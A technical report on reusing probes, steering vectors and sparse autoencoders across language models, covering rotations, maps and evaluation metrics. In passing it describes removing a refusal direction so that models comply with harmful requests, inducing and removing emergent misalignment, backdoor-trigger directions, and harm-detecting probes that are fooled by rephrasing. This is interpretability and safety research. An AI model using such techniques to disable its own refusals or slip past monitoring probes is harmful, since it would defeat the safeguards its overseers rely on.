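# Transferring Probes, Steering Vectors and Dictionaries Between Language Models

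## Probes, steering vectors, dictionaries and the three ways to reuse them

Several interpretability tools work on a language model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading input text and producing output text. Linear probes use activations to predict a property of the text, steering vectors alter them to change the model's behaviour, and sparse autoencoders break them down into parts that a person can try to name. Researchers normally build each tool on one model's activations. This report covers what happens when someone applies such a tool to a different model, which may be a fine-tuned or compressed version of the original, a model that another developer trained separately, or a model with a different architecture.

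Anyone who builds a new tool for each model has to collect labelled examples again, repeat the computation and, for a sparse autoencoder, work out what thousands of newly learned directions mean. A tool that transferred between models would save some or all of that work.

### Activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. It then runs these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time. Neither of them overwrites the token's vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, and the running total is the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a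 survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of the attention module and the feed-forward network in layer $k$. (The formula leaves out the normalisation steps between layers.) The values that a model computes for a given input are its *activations*, as opposed to its weights, which training fixes and which stay the same for every input.

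The length of the vector is the model's width, which is 3,584 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B, two openly available models of about the same size. A single coordinate rarely means much, so researchers look for directions, fixed combinations of all the coordinates, along which activations vary with some concept, such as whether a request is harmful. According to the linear representation hypothesis, projecting an activation onto such a direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activation pushes the model towards the concept. All the tools below depend on this hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues treat as a useful approximation with documented counterexamples.

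### How each tool is made

A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from activations. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained one to detect harmful requests using XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The same alarming words appear in both groups, so the safe prompt "How can I kill a Python process?" has an unsafe counterpart about killing a person. For each prompt, Tsatsos recorded the residual stream after one layer, averaged it over the last eight tokens, rescaled each coordinate to a common spread and fitted a logistic regression. This gives a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$. A new prompt with activation $x$ gets the score $w \cdot x + b$, and a positive score means "unsafe". Only the component of $x$ along $w$ affects the score, so moving an activation any distance at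 right angles to $w$ doesn't change its classification.

An even simpler method is to take the average activation on examples with a property and subtract the average on examples without it. The result is the *mean difference*, a direction that requires no fitting. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) made a sentiment probe by taking the mean difference between 50 positive and 50 negative reviews, projecting new reviews onto it, and setting the threshold halfway between the two averages. They also took the mean difference between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to get a refusal direction, which they then used to intervene.

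A *steering vector* is a vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues added a scaled refusal direction at every token position of one layer while the model wrote its answer. With its own refusal direction added, Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of a set of harmless requests. The opposite intervention, projecting the direction out, subtracts the activation's component along that direction at every layer. A model that normally refuses harmful requests then mostly complies.

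The sparse autoencoder, or *dictionary*, starts from a different problem. Models appear to represent far more concepts than their activations have coordinates, which forces the concepts' directions to overlap. A dictionary is a network trained to pull them apart again without labels. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of numbers,

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}}),$$

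where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as one that sets negative values to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as $\hat h = Dz$, a weighted sum of the columns of the matrix $D$. Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The left-hand term punishes bad reconstruction. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the entries of $z$ and so drives most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. One precaution is necessary: the columns of $D$ must have length one, since otherwise the network could shrink every entry of $z$, lengthen the columns to compensate, and lower the penalty without using fewer directions. (Some newer dictionaries drop the penalty and simply keep the $k$ largest entries.)

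Each learned direction, together with its activation value, is a *latent*. Training does not attach meanings to latents, so a person or, increasingly, an automated pipeline collects the passages on which each latent is most active and proposes a label for what they have in common. A large dictionary can have a great many latents to label, which is one reason to reuse an existing dictionary with a new model. Both the encoder, which takes in activations, and the decoder, which reconstructs them, have to fit the new model's coordinates.

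### Why coordinates survive fine-tuning

A *base model* is trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. A *chat model* is a base model trained further to follow instructions. This fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, and nothing in it rewards large-scale changes to the directions that represent concepts. A fine-tuned model should therefore represent most concepts along the same directions as its base model.

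Tsatsos's measurements broadly support this. For each prompt, Tsatsos compared the activation in a base model with the activation in a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made from it by *distillation*, in this case fine-tuning on 800,000 samples curated with a stronger model. The cosine between the two, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was between 0.79 and 0.96. Activations barely changed in checkpoints that had gone through reinforcement learning alone, with cosines of 0.9998 or more. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts turned by 17° to 35° in the distilled and chat models. Even a 35° turn leaves the direction far closer to the original than chance would, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/64.

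### Why separate training scrambles them

Two models trained independently have no shared starting point to give them the same coordinates, and the architecture doesn't fix the coordinates either. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024), a paper on compression, proved that a transformer's entire residual stream can be rotated without changing any of the model's outputs. Let $Q$ be a rotation matrix, so that $Q^\top Q$ is the identity. Multiplying every matrix that writes to the stream by $Q$ makes the stream carry $Qx$ instead of $x$. Replacing every matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ that reads from the stream with $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$ then gives each component $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Q x = W_{\text{in}}x$, the same input as before. The final output layer undoes the rotation in the same way. Normalisation between layers doesn't interfere if it only divides a vector by its length,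 because rotation preserves length. An older kind of normalisation also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out one direction, but the paper shows how to absorb that step into the neighbouring weights.

For every transformer, there are infinitely many others that produce the same outputs using different internal coordinates. A training objective that depends only on the outputs has the same value for all of them.

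In practice, training does leave some coordinates special. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) points to the normalisation layers, which scale each coordinate separately, and to earlier work that attributes the effect to Adam, the usual training algorithm, whose updates also treat each coordinate separately. But both mechanisms apply the same rule to every coordinate, so even if every concept had its own axis, two models could place the same concept on different axes.

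A two-dimensional example shows how this affects a tool. Suppose model A's first coordinate is +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, and its second is +1 for French and −1 for English. The right probe for harm is $w = (1, 0)$, which picks out the first coordinate. Model B gives the same answers as model A, but its stream is rotated by 90° anticlockwise, so that $(x, y)$ becomes $(-y, x)$.

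| Prompt | Activation in A | Probe on A | Activation in B | Same probe on B | Rotated probe on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, French | (1, 1) | 1 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| Harmful, English | (1, −1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless, French | (−1, 1) | −1 | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| Harmless, English | (−1, −1) | −1 | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |

On model B, the unchanged probe detects English. It raises no error and gives scores of the usual size, but those scores don't measure harm. The probe also fails without an error as a steering vector, because adding $(1, 0)$ shifts a prompt's representation toward harm in model A but toward English in model B. Model B still represents harm, so the probe works again when it is rotated by the same 90°, to $(0, 1)$.

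The size of the angle matters too. After a rotation by $\theta$, the unchanged probe computes $\cos\theta$ times the harm coordinate minus $\sin\theta$ times the French coordinate. At 30° these factors are 0.87 and 0.5, and all four prompts still fall on the correct side of zero. At 45° the probe can no longer classify harmful French or harmless English prompts, and beyond that it gets them wrong. A moderate rotation, like those found after fine-tuning, can therefore leave the probe working where a random rotation would break it.

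Real models, at least small ones, seem to behave much like the toy. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model, each trained from a different random starting point. A dictionary from one copy, applied unchanged to the others, did worse at most layers than always guessing the average activation. After McCann fitted a single rotation for each pair of copies, the same dictionary captured 85% to 99% of the variation. The fitted rotations were about as far from "no rotation" as random rotations of that size would be, with an average distance of 31.99 compared with an expected 32.00. This is one independent researcher's result on a very small model, and McCann leaves models above ten billion parameters as an open test.

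*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) raised the possibility that the residual stream aligns with the input embedding, the table that assigns each token its starting vector. Models with the same embedding might then be compatible without any conversion. One result from McCann is discouraging. In an experiment with a tiny transformer trained on bracket-matching, four copies used the original's frozen input and output weights, but the original's dictionary still failed at every point inside the network.

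Models from different developers usually differ in width as well, and then the unchanged tool cannot run. For example, a vector of 3,584 numbers cannot be added to one of 4,096. Equal widths may be more misleading. A probe trained on Qwen2.5-14B would run on Qwen2.5-32B because both have a width of 5,120, but that would not show that its scores were meaningful.

### Three kinds of reuse

When someone reports that a tool "transfers", they may mean any of three procedures, and these support quite different conclusions.

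*Unchanged transfer* applies the source model's tool directly to the target model's activations. If it works, the two models have compatible coordinates, at least along the directions that the tool uses. A probe uses only one direction, so it can transfer even if the rest of the space has moved. Transferring a dictionary is a much stricter test because it uses thousands of directions. Failure is harder to interpret, since the concept may be intact in other coordinates, as harm was in model B. Success usually depends on whether the models are related. Tsatsos cites earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. In that work, directions that exposed the trigger transferred only between models that shared a base model.

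*Mapped transfer* runs both models on the same prompts, fits a function from one set of activations to the other, and applies that function to the tool. The rotations in McCann's experiment are such maps, and a more general linear map can also connect models of different widths. The prompts don't need labels for the property in question. If the function maps a direction that governs refusal in one model to one that governs refusal in the other, that is evidence that the models have corresponding structure. For Armstrong and colleagues, this evidence is the main benefit of transferring a refusal direction, because anyone with the harmful and harmless prompts could build one directly in the target. For their sentiment probe and their direction for picking correct answers, transfer did remove the need for labels on the target.

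A successful transfer can imply a close or a loose correspondence between models, depending on what the experimenter measured. After rotation, McCann's dictionary reconstructed the other Pythia copies' activations well, but the average correlation between a latent's activity on one copy and on another was only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer. A dictionary can evidently reconstruct a second model's activations even when many of its latents respond to different text there, and the labels people gave those latents would then no longer hold.

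*Repeating the method* means building the tool from scratch on the new model, using that model's own activations and fresh labels or fresh training. The result is a *native tool*, which is the baseline for judging the other two procedures. Repeating the method is often the natural choice when the new model has a very different architecture. But if separately trained sentiment probes work on two models, this shows only that sentiment can be predicted linearly from the activations of both. The labels supplied the concept each time, so the two probes' directions may be unrelated. Barez and colleagues make a related distinction between weak universality, where models arrive at the same algorithms in different internal representations, and strong universality, where the representations themselves converge. They find the strong form less well supported. A method that works on both models is compatible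 with either form. Repeating the method may save the time needed to invent a new one, but it doesn't reduce the labels or computation required.

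## How the success of a transfer is measured

Researchers score a transferred dictionary by how well it rebuilds the target model's activations, a probe by how well it separates examples, and a steering vector by how much it changes the model's behaviour. Any of these scores can be high or low for reasons unrelated to the transfer. Comparing the transferred tool with one built directly on the target model removes some of the ambiguity, and controls remove more. In several studies, a control reversed the conclusion that the score alone suggested.

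### Scores for dictionaries

*Explained variance* is the share of the variation in activations that a dictionary's reconstruction captures. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), a study of how latents influence one another, uses the formula

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x-\hat x)}{\operatorname{Var}(x)}.$$

Suppose a model's activations have one coordinate and two possible values, 9 and 11. A dictionary that always outputs 10 doesn't distinguish between them. Its errors, −1 and 1, vary as much as the activations do, so it scores 0. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, uses the same name for a different quantity, $1 - \|x-\hat x\|^2/\|x\|^2$. By that formula, the same dictionary scores 99%, because the activations are large compared with how much they vary.

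The first formula also misses constant errors, which matters for transfer. If a dictionary from another model turns 9 and 11 into 14 and 16, both errors are −5. Because the errors don't vary, the score is 100%. Dividing the mean squared error by the variance catches both faults, and any dictionary that does worse than guessing the average gets a negative score. Explained variances from two papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

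A dictionary can also capture most of the variation and still drop a small component that the model relies on. *Loss recovered* tests for this by running the model with the reconstruction in place of the real activations and checking how well it still predicts the next token. Let $L$ be the intact model's prediction loss, $L_{\text{rec}}$ the loss with reconstructions, and $L_0$ the loss with the activations set to zero. The definition in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) is then

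$$\text{LR} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rec}} - L}{L_0 - L}.$$

If a model's loss is 2.0 when intact, 2.5 with reconstructions and 12.0 with zeros, loss recovered is 95%, even though the rise of 0.5 means that the model typically gives the correct next token about 40% less probability than before. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) objects that zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. A dictionary with 16 million latents, inserted into GPT-4, recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure, but the resulting loss was what one would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

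The baseline can even reverse a ranking. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a dictionary for a model's embeddings raised the loss by 0.17 and scored 98% on loss recovered, while a dictionary for one attention layer raised it by only 0.03 but scored 94%. Deleting the embeddings harms the model far more than deleting one attention layer, so the same increase in loss lowers the attention layer's score more. *Llama Scope* avoids the problem by reporting the raw increase in loss. The KL score in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) compares the model's whole output distribution with and without the dictionary, but it divides by the effect of zeroing, so the inflated baseline remains. Two dictionaries at the same layer of the same model share a baseline, but even then a drop from 99% to 98% means the increase in loss has doubled. In some tests on altered models, loss recovered and explained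 variance also gave conflicting results for the same dictionary.

Both scores should come with the *number of active latents*, or L0, averaged over inputs. If three tokens activate 20, 40 and 60 latents, L0 is 40. Activating more latents usually improves reconstruction but makes each activation harder to interpret. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one type of dictionary recovered 96.1% of the loss with data budgets of both 25 million and 500 million, but the larger budget reduced L0 from 331 to 268, an improvement that loss recovered does not reflect. L0 does not show which latents are active, so an encoder applied to the wrong coordinates may activate 40 irrelevant latents and still have an L0 of 40.

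### Scores for probes

*AUC* is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, $\Pr(s_+ > s_-)$. It depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a probe flags every prompt that scores above zero, and all its scores rise by 2.5 when it moves to another model:

| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | AUC | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
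| Source model | 3, 2, 1, −1 | −0.5, −2, −3, −4 | 0.94 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Target model | 5.5, 4.5, 3.5, 1.5 | 2, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | 0.94 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The transfer is perfect by AUC, but a filter built on this probe now blocks half of the harmless prompts. Tsatsos observed a milder version of this problem on OR-Bench, a benchmark that includes benign prompts that sound harmful. AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.042 when the probes moved from base models to distilled ones. But at the unchanged threshold, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of the benign prompts on the distilled models, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models.

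*Recall at a fixed false-positive rate* is more relevant to monitoring. The experimenter chooses a false-positive rate $\alpha$, finds the threshold $t_\alpha$ that this share of negative examples score above, and reports the share of positive examples whose scores $s_+$ exceed it, $\Pr(s_+ > t_\alpha)$. If 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts and 60 of 100 harmful ones score above the threshold, recall is 60% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

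This measure also hides a shifted threshold if the experimenter chooses $t_\alpha$ afresh on the target model. The shift is visible only if the experimenter keeps the source's threshold and reports both error rates. Small test sets make the threshold unreliable, since 1% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest is two or three prompts. A threshold may not carry over to new data either. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but these caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

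To compare a transferred probe with a native one, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use the *retained share of above-chance AUC*:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{transferred}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{native}} - 0.5}.$$

A native AUC of 0.90 and a transferred AUC of 0.82 give $\rho$ = 0.32/0.40 = 80%, after subtracting the chance AUC of 0.5 from each. Without the subtraction, the ratio would be 91%, and a probe that guessed at random would still get 56%. A native AUC of 0.55 and a transferred AUC of 0.54 also give $\rho$ = 80%, although neither probe is useful, so $\rho$ should be reported with both AUCs.

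### Scores for steering vectors

Armstrong and colleagues measure steering by *recovery*,

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0},$$

where $E$ is the behaviour of interest, such as the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, and $E_0$ is its value without intervention. If a model refuses 5% of requests unaided, 85% with its own refusal direction and 65% with a carried one, recovery is 60/80, or 75%.

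When the native vector has no effect, the denominator is zero and recovery is undefined. When the native effect is tiny, recovery can take almost any value. For example, if the refusal rate is 5% with no intervention, 7% with the native vector and 9% with the carried one, recovery is 200%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore average only over targets on which the native tool works and leaves the output coherent, so their averages describe only those models. They excluded Gemma-2-27B from one test because removing its own refusal direction made every response repetitive.

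Recovery can also be misleading when the native effect is modest. Gemma-2-2B correctly answers 52% of the questions in ARC, a multiple-choice science test, without help and 65% with its own correctness direction. A direction that reduced the model to random guessing, with 25% correct, would have a recovery of −208%. In these experiments, random directions averaged about −150% on ARC and −6% on another test. Native directions gained much more on the other test, so these figures don't mean that random directions did 25 times as much harm on ARC.

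Recovery also leaves out whatever else the vector changes. A stronger push usually has more effect on everything, so a carried vector might match a native one simply by being applied harder. Sadeghi and Becker compare vectors at *equal side effect*. They measure how far each vector changes the model's next-token probabilities after a set $N$ of neutral sentences, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

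$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N}\sum_v p_0(v \mid x)\,\ln\frac{p_0(v \mid x)}{p_T(v \mid x)}.$$

Here $v$ runs over possible next tokens, $p_0$ is the probability without steering and $p_T$ the probability with it. If steering changes the odds between two possible tokens from 50:50 to 80:20, $K$ is 0.22 for that sentence. The experimenter adjusts the strength of each vector until $K$ is the same for all of them, then compares their effects. Suppose a native and a carried vector each raise refusals by 40 points, but the carried one has four times the side effect. If reducing its strength to match the native vector's $K$ leaves an increase of only 15 points, its recovery at equal side effect is 38%, compared with 100% before the adjustment. As Sadeghi and Becker note, the method equalises disruption only on neutral text. A vector could have little effect on encyclopaedia sentences and still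 garble the answers that the experiment is about.

### Random directions and a failed transfer

A transferred vector's success is weak evidence of correspondence between models if any sufficiently large disturbance would change the behaviour. The simplest control for this is a random vector of the same length. Another is a random vector orthogonal to the transferred one, which is nearly the same test because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost orthogonal anyway. Armstrong and colleagues add a third control, in which they pass a random source direction through the same map to test whether the map's outputs have some effect regardless of the input.

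Plain random vectors may be too weak a baseline, because they point mostly along directions in which the model's activations hardly vary. *SteerCheck* (2026), a procedure for auditing steering results, also draws random directions from the eight dimensions along which activations vary most. Another of its controls takes the activation differences between paired prompts, whose average is the steering vector, and flips the sign of each at random before averaging. This cancels much of the shift that the differences share, but with only 16 pairs, about a quarter of it typically remains.

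For mapped transfer, the analogous control would fit the map on *shuffled pairs*, matching each source activation with the target's activation for a different prompt. This map still produces vectors within the target's usual range of activations, but it contains no information about which source direction corresponds to which target direction. This control is not among the three standard controls of Armstrong and colleagues or those in the next study.

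In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four small chat models from different families on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. Such training can make a model misbehave on unrelated requests, an effect called emergent misalignment. Syed measured this effect by counting how many of 115 prompts led to an answer containing stray code or references to insecure code. The misalignment direction was the fine-tuned model's average activation at the last layer minus the original model's. Syed used a fitted linear map to transfer each model's direction to the other three, and subtracted it there.

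In six of the twelve model pairs, the carried direction removed the code from 13 to 46 answers. Syed then tried three control vectors of matching length for each pair. In the table below, a control fails if it removed the code from at least half as many answers as the carried direction did.

| Source → target | Answers with code, before → after | Random | Orthogonal | Wrong layer or source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
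| Gemma → Qwen | 70 → 27 | fail | pass | fail |
| Qwen → Llama | 79 → 33 | fail | fail | fail |
| Gemma → Llama | 79 → 56 | fail | fail | fail |
| Qwen → Ministral | 55 → 30 | fail | fail | pass |
| Gemma → Ministral | 55 → 35 | fail | fail | fail |
| Ministral → Llama | 82 → 69 | fail | fail | fail |

Without the controls, this result would have looked like evidence of a misalignment direction shared by several model families. The native directions did much better, cutting the count by 21 to 51 answers and passing every control in Qwen, Llama and Ministral. Gemma's native direction failed the random control with one seed and passed with three others.

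In Llama, random vectors matched to the native direction changed at most 2 of the 115 answers, but those matched to the direction carried from Qwen must have changed at least 23, half as many as the carried direction itself changed. Syed suggests that the target may be sensitive to disturbance near its misalignment direction, but this doesn't explain why random vectors had such different effects in the two tests. A difference in length might explain it. If the carried vectors were longer than the native ones, their random controls were longer too, and a long enough vector will disrupt any model. Repeating the comparison at equal KL divergence would test this.

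Syed's measure is also easy to satisfy by damaging the model, because it counts the loss of a behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) instead tested whether a transferred direction could induce one. They added a direction associated with emergent misalignment to a model that shared only its pretraining with the source, and 2.83% of its answers became misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small but harder to attribute to general disruption, though the shared pretraining makes this an easier transfer than Syed's. In Armstrong and colleagues' tests, which count added refusals across model families, random directions recovered at most 1% of the native effect.

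### Probes that only need the words

A transferred probe is compared with a classifier that uses only the input text. If harmful and harmless test prompts use different vocabulary, a classifier that counts words will separate them without using any model's activations. A transferred probe that does no better than this classifier gives no evidence that the two models represent harm in the same way.

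*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares probes that detect malicious requests with a naive Bayes classifier that uses only the frequencies of words and short word sequences. On test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts, the probes were more than 98% accurate. The naive Bayes classifier scored between 84% and 100%, and above 95% on most combinations of datasets.

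This shows that words were enough for the task, but not whether the probes relied on them. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts with something innocent and keep the sentence structure, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. Accuracy fell by 60 to 90 percentage points because the probes still flagged the harmless versions as malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased those versions to remove the typical structure as well, accuracy returned to between 83% and 100%, which shows that the probes had learned how malicious requests tend to be phrased.

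A probe's advantage over a text-only classifier depends on the test set. On XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words, Tsatsos found AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93 for probes and 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, the text-only classifier reached 0.64 and one of the four probes reached only 0.67.

Even when a transferred tool outperforms a text-only baseline, it may be possible to build a competing tool directly in the target model from the same prompts, as with the refusal direction of Armstrong and colleagues. They also compared their transferred correctness and sentiment tools with tools extracted from the target's activations without labels, and the transferred tools did better.

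### Information without influence

A probe that transfers shows that the target's activations contain some information, but the target may not use it. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) gives an example within a single model. A direction for the authority of a source, found on facts about states, separated prompts about countries with an AUC of at least 0.995, and the reverse transfer also worked. Intervening with the imported direction had almost no effect on which source the model relied on, and the largest effects at any layer were 0.014 and 0.038. Similarly, in Syed's transfer between models, the direction carried from Ministral to Qwen separated fine-tuned from original activations with 85% accuracy, but subtracting it changed the number of answers with code by one.

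In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) used 800 reasoning problems to train probes on one model to predict whether it would answer correctly, then used those probes to predict the correctness of other models. Average accuracy was 66%, about 3 points above the 62.9% that always predicting the more common outcome would have got. Probes trained on shuffled labels got 55%, so comparing against them alone makes the transfer look larger.

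Usama and Chang next removed the part of the activations that the probes used, and 1.5% of the models' answers changed. That figure is very imprecise because it comes from the five problems that all 14 models in the main group had solved. On 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5% of answers changed. They conclude that models share information about correctness but mostly don't use it to produce answers.

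A weakness of this test is that the probe may have identified the wrong direction in the activations. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compared probe directions with directions trained to change the model's output. Probes fitted without a penalty on large weights were almost at right angles to these causal directions, at 85° and 90° in two experiments. With a well-chosen penalty, the angles fell to 26° and 29°. Removing a badly fitted probe's direction could therefore leave intact the information that the model uses. Usama and Chang applied a penalty, but they didn't choose it by its causal effect. A probe can also predict correctness by detecting how hard a problem is, and there is no reason to expect difficulty to determine the answer.

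### How far two dictionaries agree on one model

Some studies train a separate dictionary on each model and count how many latents match. Interpreting that count requires knowing how many latents would match between two dictionaries trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured this baseline by changing only the random seed that set a dictionary's starting weights.

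They paired each latent in one dictionary with a unique partner in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest total cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder's vectors and once with the decoder's. A latent counted as shared if both procedures chose the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. According to an earlier write-up from EleutherAI, where both researchers work, this cut-off excludes over 99% of the latents on which the two procedures disagree.

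Two dictionaries with 131,000 latents each, trained on the output of the same feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. A 30% match between dictionaries from two different models would therefore not be evidence that the models differ. Two dictionaries with about 32,000 latents on the smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%. Longer training increased the overlap, and adding latents reduced it. Dictionaries trained with the penalty $\lambda\|z\|_1$ overlapped more than those that keep the $k$ largest entries, and earlier studies of small dictionaries trained with such a penalty on GPT-2 found more than 90% shared. A fair comparison between models needs a same-model baseline with dictionaries of the same kind, size and training.

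A latent without a close match in the other dictionary may still be meaningful. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label predicted its activity with 86.5% accuracy, but its cosine similarity to its assigned partner was only 0.10. A missing match is therefore weak evidence that the second model lacks the concept.

Matches can also be misleading. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. They suspect this is why another group could match latents between neighbouring layers.

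## The mathematics of carrying a tool through a map

In mapped transfer, an experimenter fits a function from a source model A's activations to a target model B's. Most of the maps below are *affine*, which means that they consist of a matrix $M$ and an offset $m$ such that

$$h_B \approx M h_A + m.$$

Here $M$ has one column for each of A's coordinates and one row for each of B's. The correct way to carry the tool into B depends on whether the tool adds something to the activations, computes a score from them, or does both.

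### Fitting the map

Models from different developers usually split a text into different tokens, so their activations don't match up token by token. Armstrong and colleagues, like Sadeghi and Becker, avoid the problem by using only the last token of each text. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) works within model families that share a tokenizer, so it can pair the activations at every token.

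The layers also have to correspond. Armstrong and colleagues use layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway through each model. Chen and colleagues pick a layer in the smaller model, then find the layer in the larger model whose activations correlate best with those of the first.

A map from 4,096 coordinates to 3,584 has 14.7 million entries, and the general-purpose maps of Armstrong and colleagues rest on only 5,400 prompts. Plain least squares would fit many accidents of those prompts. *Ridge regression* discourages this by penalising large entries. Let $X$ and $Y$ contain the activations of A and B, one text per row, after subtraction of each model's average. Ridge regression minimises

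$$\|Y - XM^\top\|^2 + \lambda\|M\|^2,$$

and the solution is

$$M = Y^\top X\,(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

A larger penalty $\lambda$ makes $M$ smaller. Armstrong and colleagues choose the $\lambda$ whose maps best predict each prompt's activation when fitted on all the other prompts. The offset $m$ is then set so that the map sends A's average activation to B's.

### Steering vectors go forward

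A steering vector is a displacement. Adding $\delta$ moves model A's activation from $h$ to $h + \delta$, and the map turns this into a movement of

$$[M(h+\delta) + m] - [Mh + m] = M\delta.$$

The offset cancels, so the steering vector for B is $M\delta$. If $\delta$ is a mean difference, mapping every example's activation and then subtracting one mapped average from the other gives the same vector. Armstrong and colleagues do this, but they also rescale the mapped activations to length one, so the equivalence is approximate.

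Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, write the carried vector as $M\delta + m$ instead. Taken literally, their formula adds the same constant to every steering vector. If $M$ leaves vectors unchanged and $m = (3, 0)$, the opposite vectors $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$ become $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, which are only 37° apart. The distortion is small if $m$ is short compared with $M\delta$.

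The map gives a direction but not a reliable strength, partly because the ridge penalty shrinks $M$. Sadeghi and Becker therefore rescale the mapped vector to length one and set the steering strength to a multiple of the length of B's activations.

### Probes go backward

A probe is a function of the activation. In model A its score is $w \cdot h_A + b$. To get the same score in B, the experimenter has to convert B's activation back into A's coordinates with a reverse map, $h_A \approx N h_B + n$. Substituting this gives

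$$w \cdot (N h_B + n) + b = (N^\top w) \cdot h_B + (w \cdot n + b).$$

The carried probe's weight vector is $N^\top w$, the transpose of the reverse map's matrix applied to the original weights. This time the offset $n$ doesn't cancel, and it adds the constant $w \cdot n$ to every score. Leaving out that constant would change the error rates at a fixed threshold but not the AUC.

A small example shows how much the two rules can differ. Let $M = \operatorname{diag}(2, 0.5)$, which doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. The reverse map is $N = \operatorname{diag}(0.5, 2)$. The vector $(1, 1)$ becomes $(2, 0.5)$ as a steering vector and $(0.5, 2)$ as a probe. The cosine between these two results is $2/4.25 = 0.47$, so they are about 62° apart.

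| Activation in A | Score in A with (1, 1) | Activation in B | Score in B with (0.5, 2) | Score in B with (2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | (6, 0.5) | 4 | 12.25 |
| (1, 4) | 5 | (2, 2) | 5 | 5 |

The probe rule reproduces A's scores. B's first coordinate is twice as large as A's, so the probe has to give it half the weight. The steering rule doubles the weight instead and reverses the order of the two examples. Using the probe rule on a steering vector is just as bad. Adding $(0.5, 2)$ to an activation in B has the effect of adding $(0.25, 4)$ in A, which is almost entirely along the second coordinate.

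The difference comes from uneven stretching. If an invertible map stretches one direction $r$ times as much as another, the angle between the two carried versions of a vector can be up to $\arccos\frac{2r}{1+r^2}$. This is 37° for $r = 2$, 62° for $r = 4$ (the example above) and 79° for $r = 10$.

Armstrong and colleagues carry their sentiment and correctness tools forward, even though they use them only to compute scores. This is legitimate because both tools are built from average activations. The map sends A's averages approximately to B's, so subtracting the mapped averages gives approximately B's own mean difference, which is the native tool. But this differs from the probe that the probe rule produces, because that probe imitates A's scores. In the table, $(2, 0.5)$ is what B's native mean difference would be if A's were $(1, 1)$.

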